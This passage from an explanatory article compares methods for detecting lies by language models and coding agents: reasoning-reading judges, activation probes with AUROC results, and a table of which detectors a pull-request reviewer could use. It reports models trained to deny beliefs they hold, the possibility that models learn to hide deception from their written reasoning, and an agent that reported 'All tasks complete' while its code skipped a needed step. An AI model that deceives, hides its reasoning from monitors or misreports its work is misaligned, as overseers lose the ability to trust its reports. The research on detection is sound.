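The judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, far better than the others, partly because of how the test was designed. To check that the trained models held the beliefs they denied, Cooney and colleagues discarded any of the models' responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, so the remaining responses all contained evidence this judge could read. The judge would have less evidence from a model that did not write down its plan, and some models may learn to keep signs of deception out of their reasoning.

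### Probing the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers, often a weighted sum of them. Because a probe doesn't rely on the words alone, it could in principle distinguish a deceptive message from an honest one with the same wording.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six small open models argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes performed near chance on the smallest models, but the best probes exceeded 90% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that telling the models which answer to defend may not capture true deception.

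Al Zami and colleagues come closest to testing the identical-message problem. To build a probe, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and placed the same scripted denials after both sets. They took the difference in average activations between the sets as a "knowledge direction", used it to rank lies and honest denials with the same wording, and compared it with 1,000 random directions.

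| Model | AUROC of the probe | Upper end of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma test had only 34 lies, and its replies shared only their opening sentence. For Llama and Mistral, the activations clearly contained information that the words did not. Some of that information may have been about the topic rather than the lie, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

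The probe is also far from practical use. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught an average of 21% of Llama's lies across five datasets. None of the six detectors the researchers tested this way caught at least half of the lies on any model.

### What could run in a coding pipeline

These methods differ most in the access they require.

| Method | What it reads | Who could use it on a pull request | Tested on coding messages |
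|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the code | Message and code change | Anyone who can see the pull request | Yes, with artificial errors |
| FaithDetector | Report and record of the work | The agent's operator, or a reviewer with the logs | Yes, with real reports |
| DECOR | Message and relevant facts | Anyone who can supply the facts | No |
| Judge with the reasoning | Conversation and written reasoning | The agent's operator, if the model's provider reveals the reasoning | No |
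| Activation probe | Internal activations | The model's developer, or anyone who runs an open model | No |

A company that runs its own agents could use FaithDetector now, since it can keep the records. A volunteer maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent usually has only the message, the code and the results of any automated tests. The maintainer could give the test results to DECOR as facts, but nobody has published a test of how well that works. A log supplied by the stranger would be weaker evidence than one from the platform, because the stranger could edit it.

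The first claim in "All tests pass and behaviour is unchanged" needs no detector because the project can run the tests on the submitted code. The claim about behaviour is harder to check because tests cover only some of what a program does. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent's tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the step that would have restored missing indexes in some database tables.
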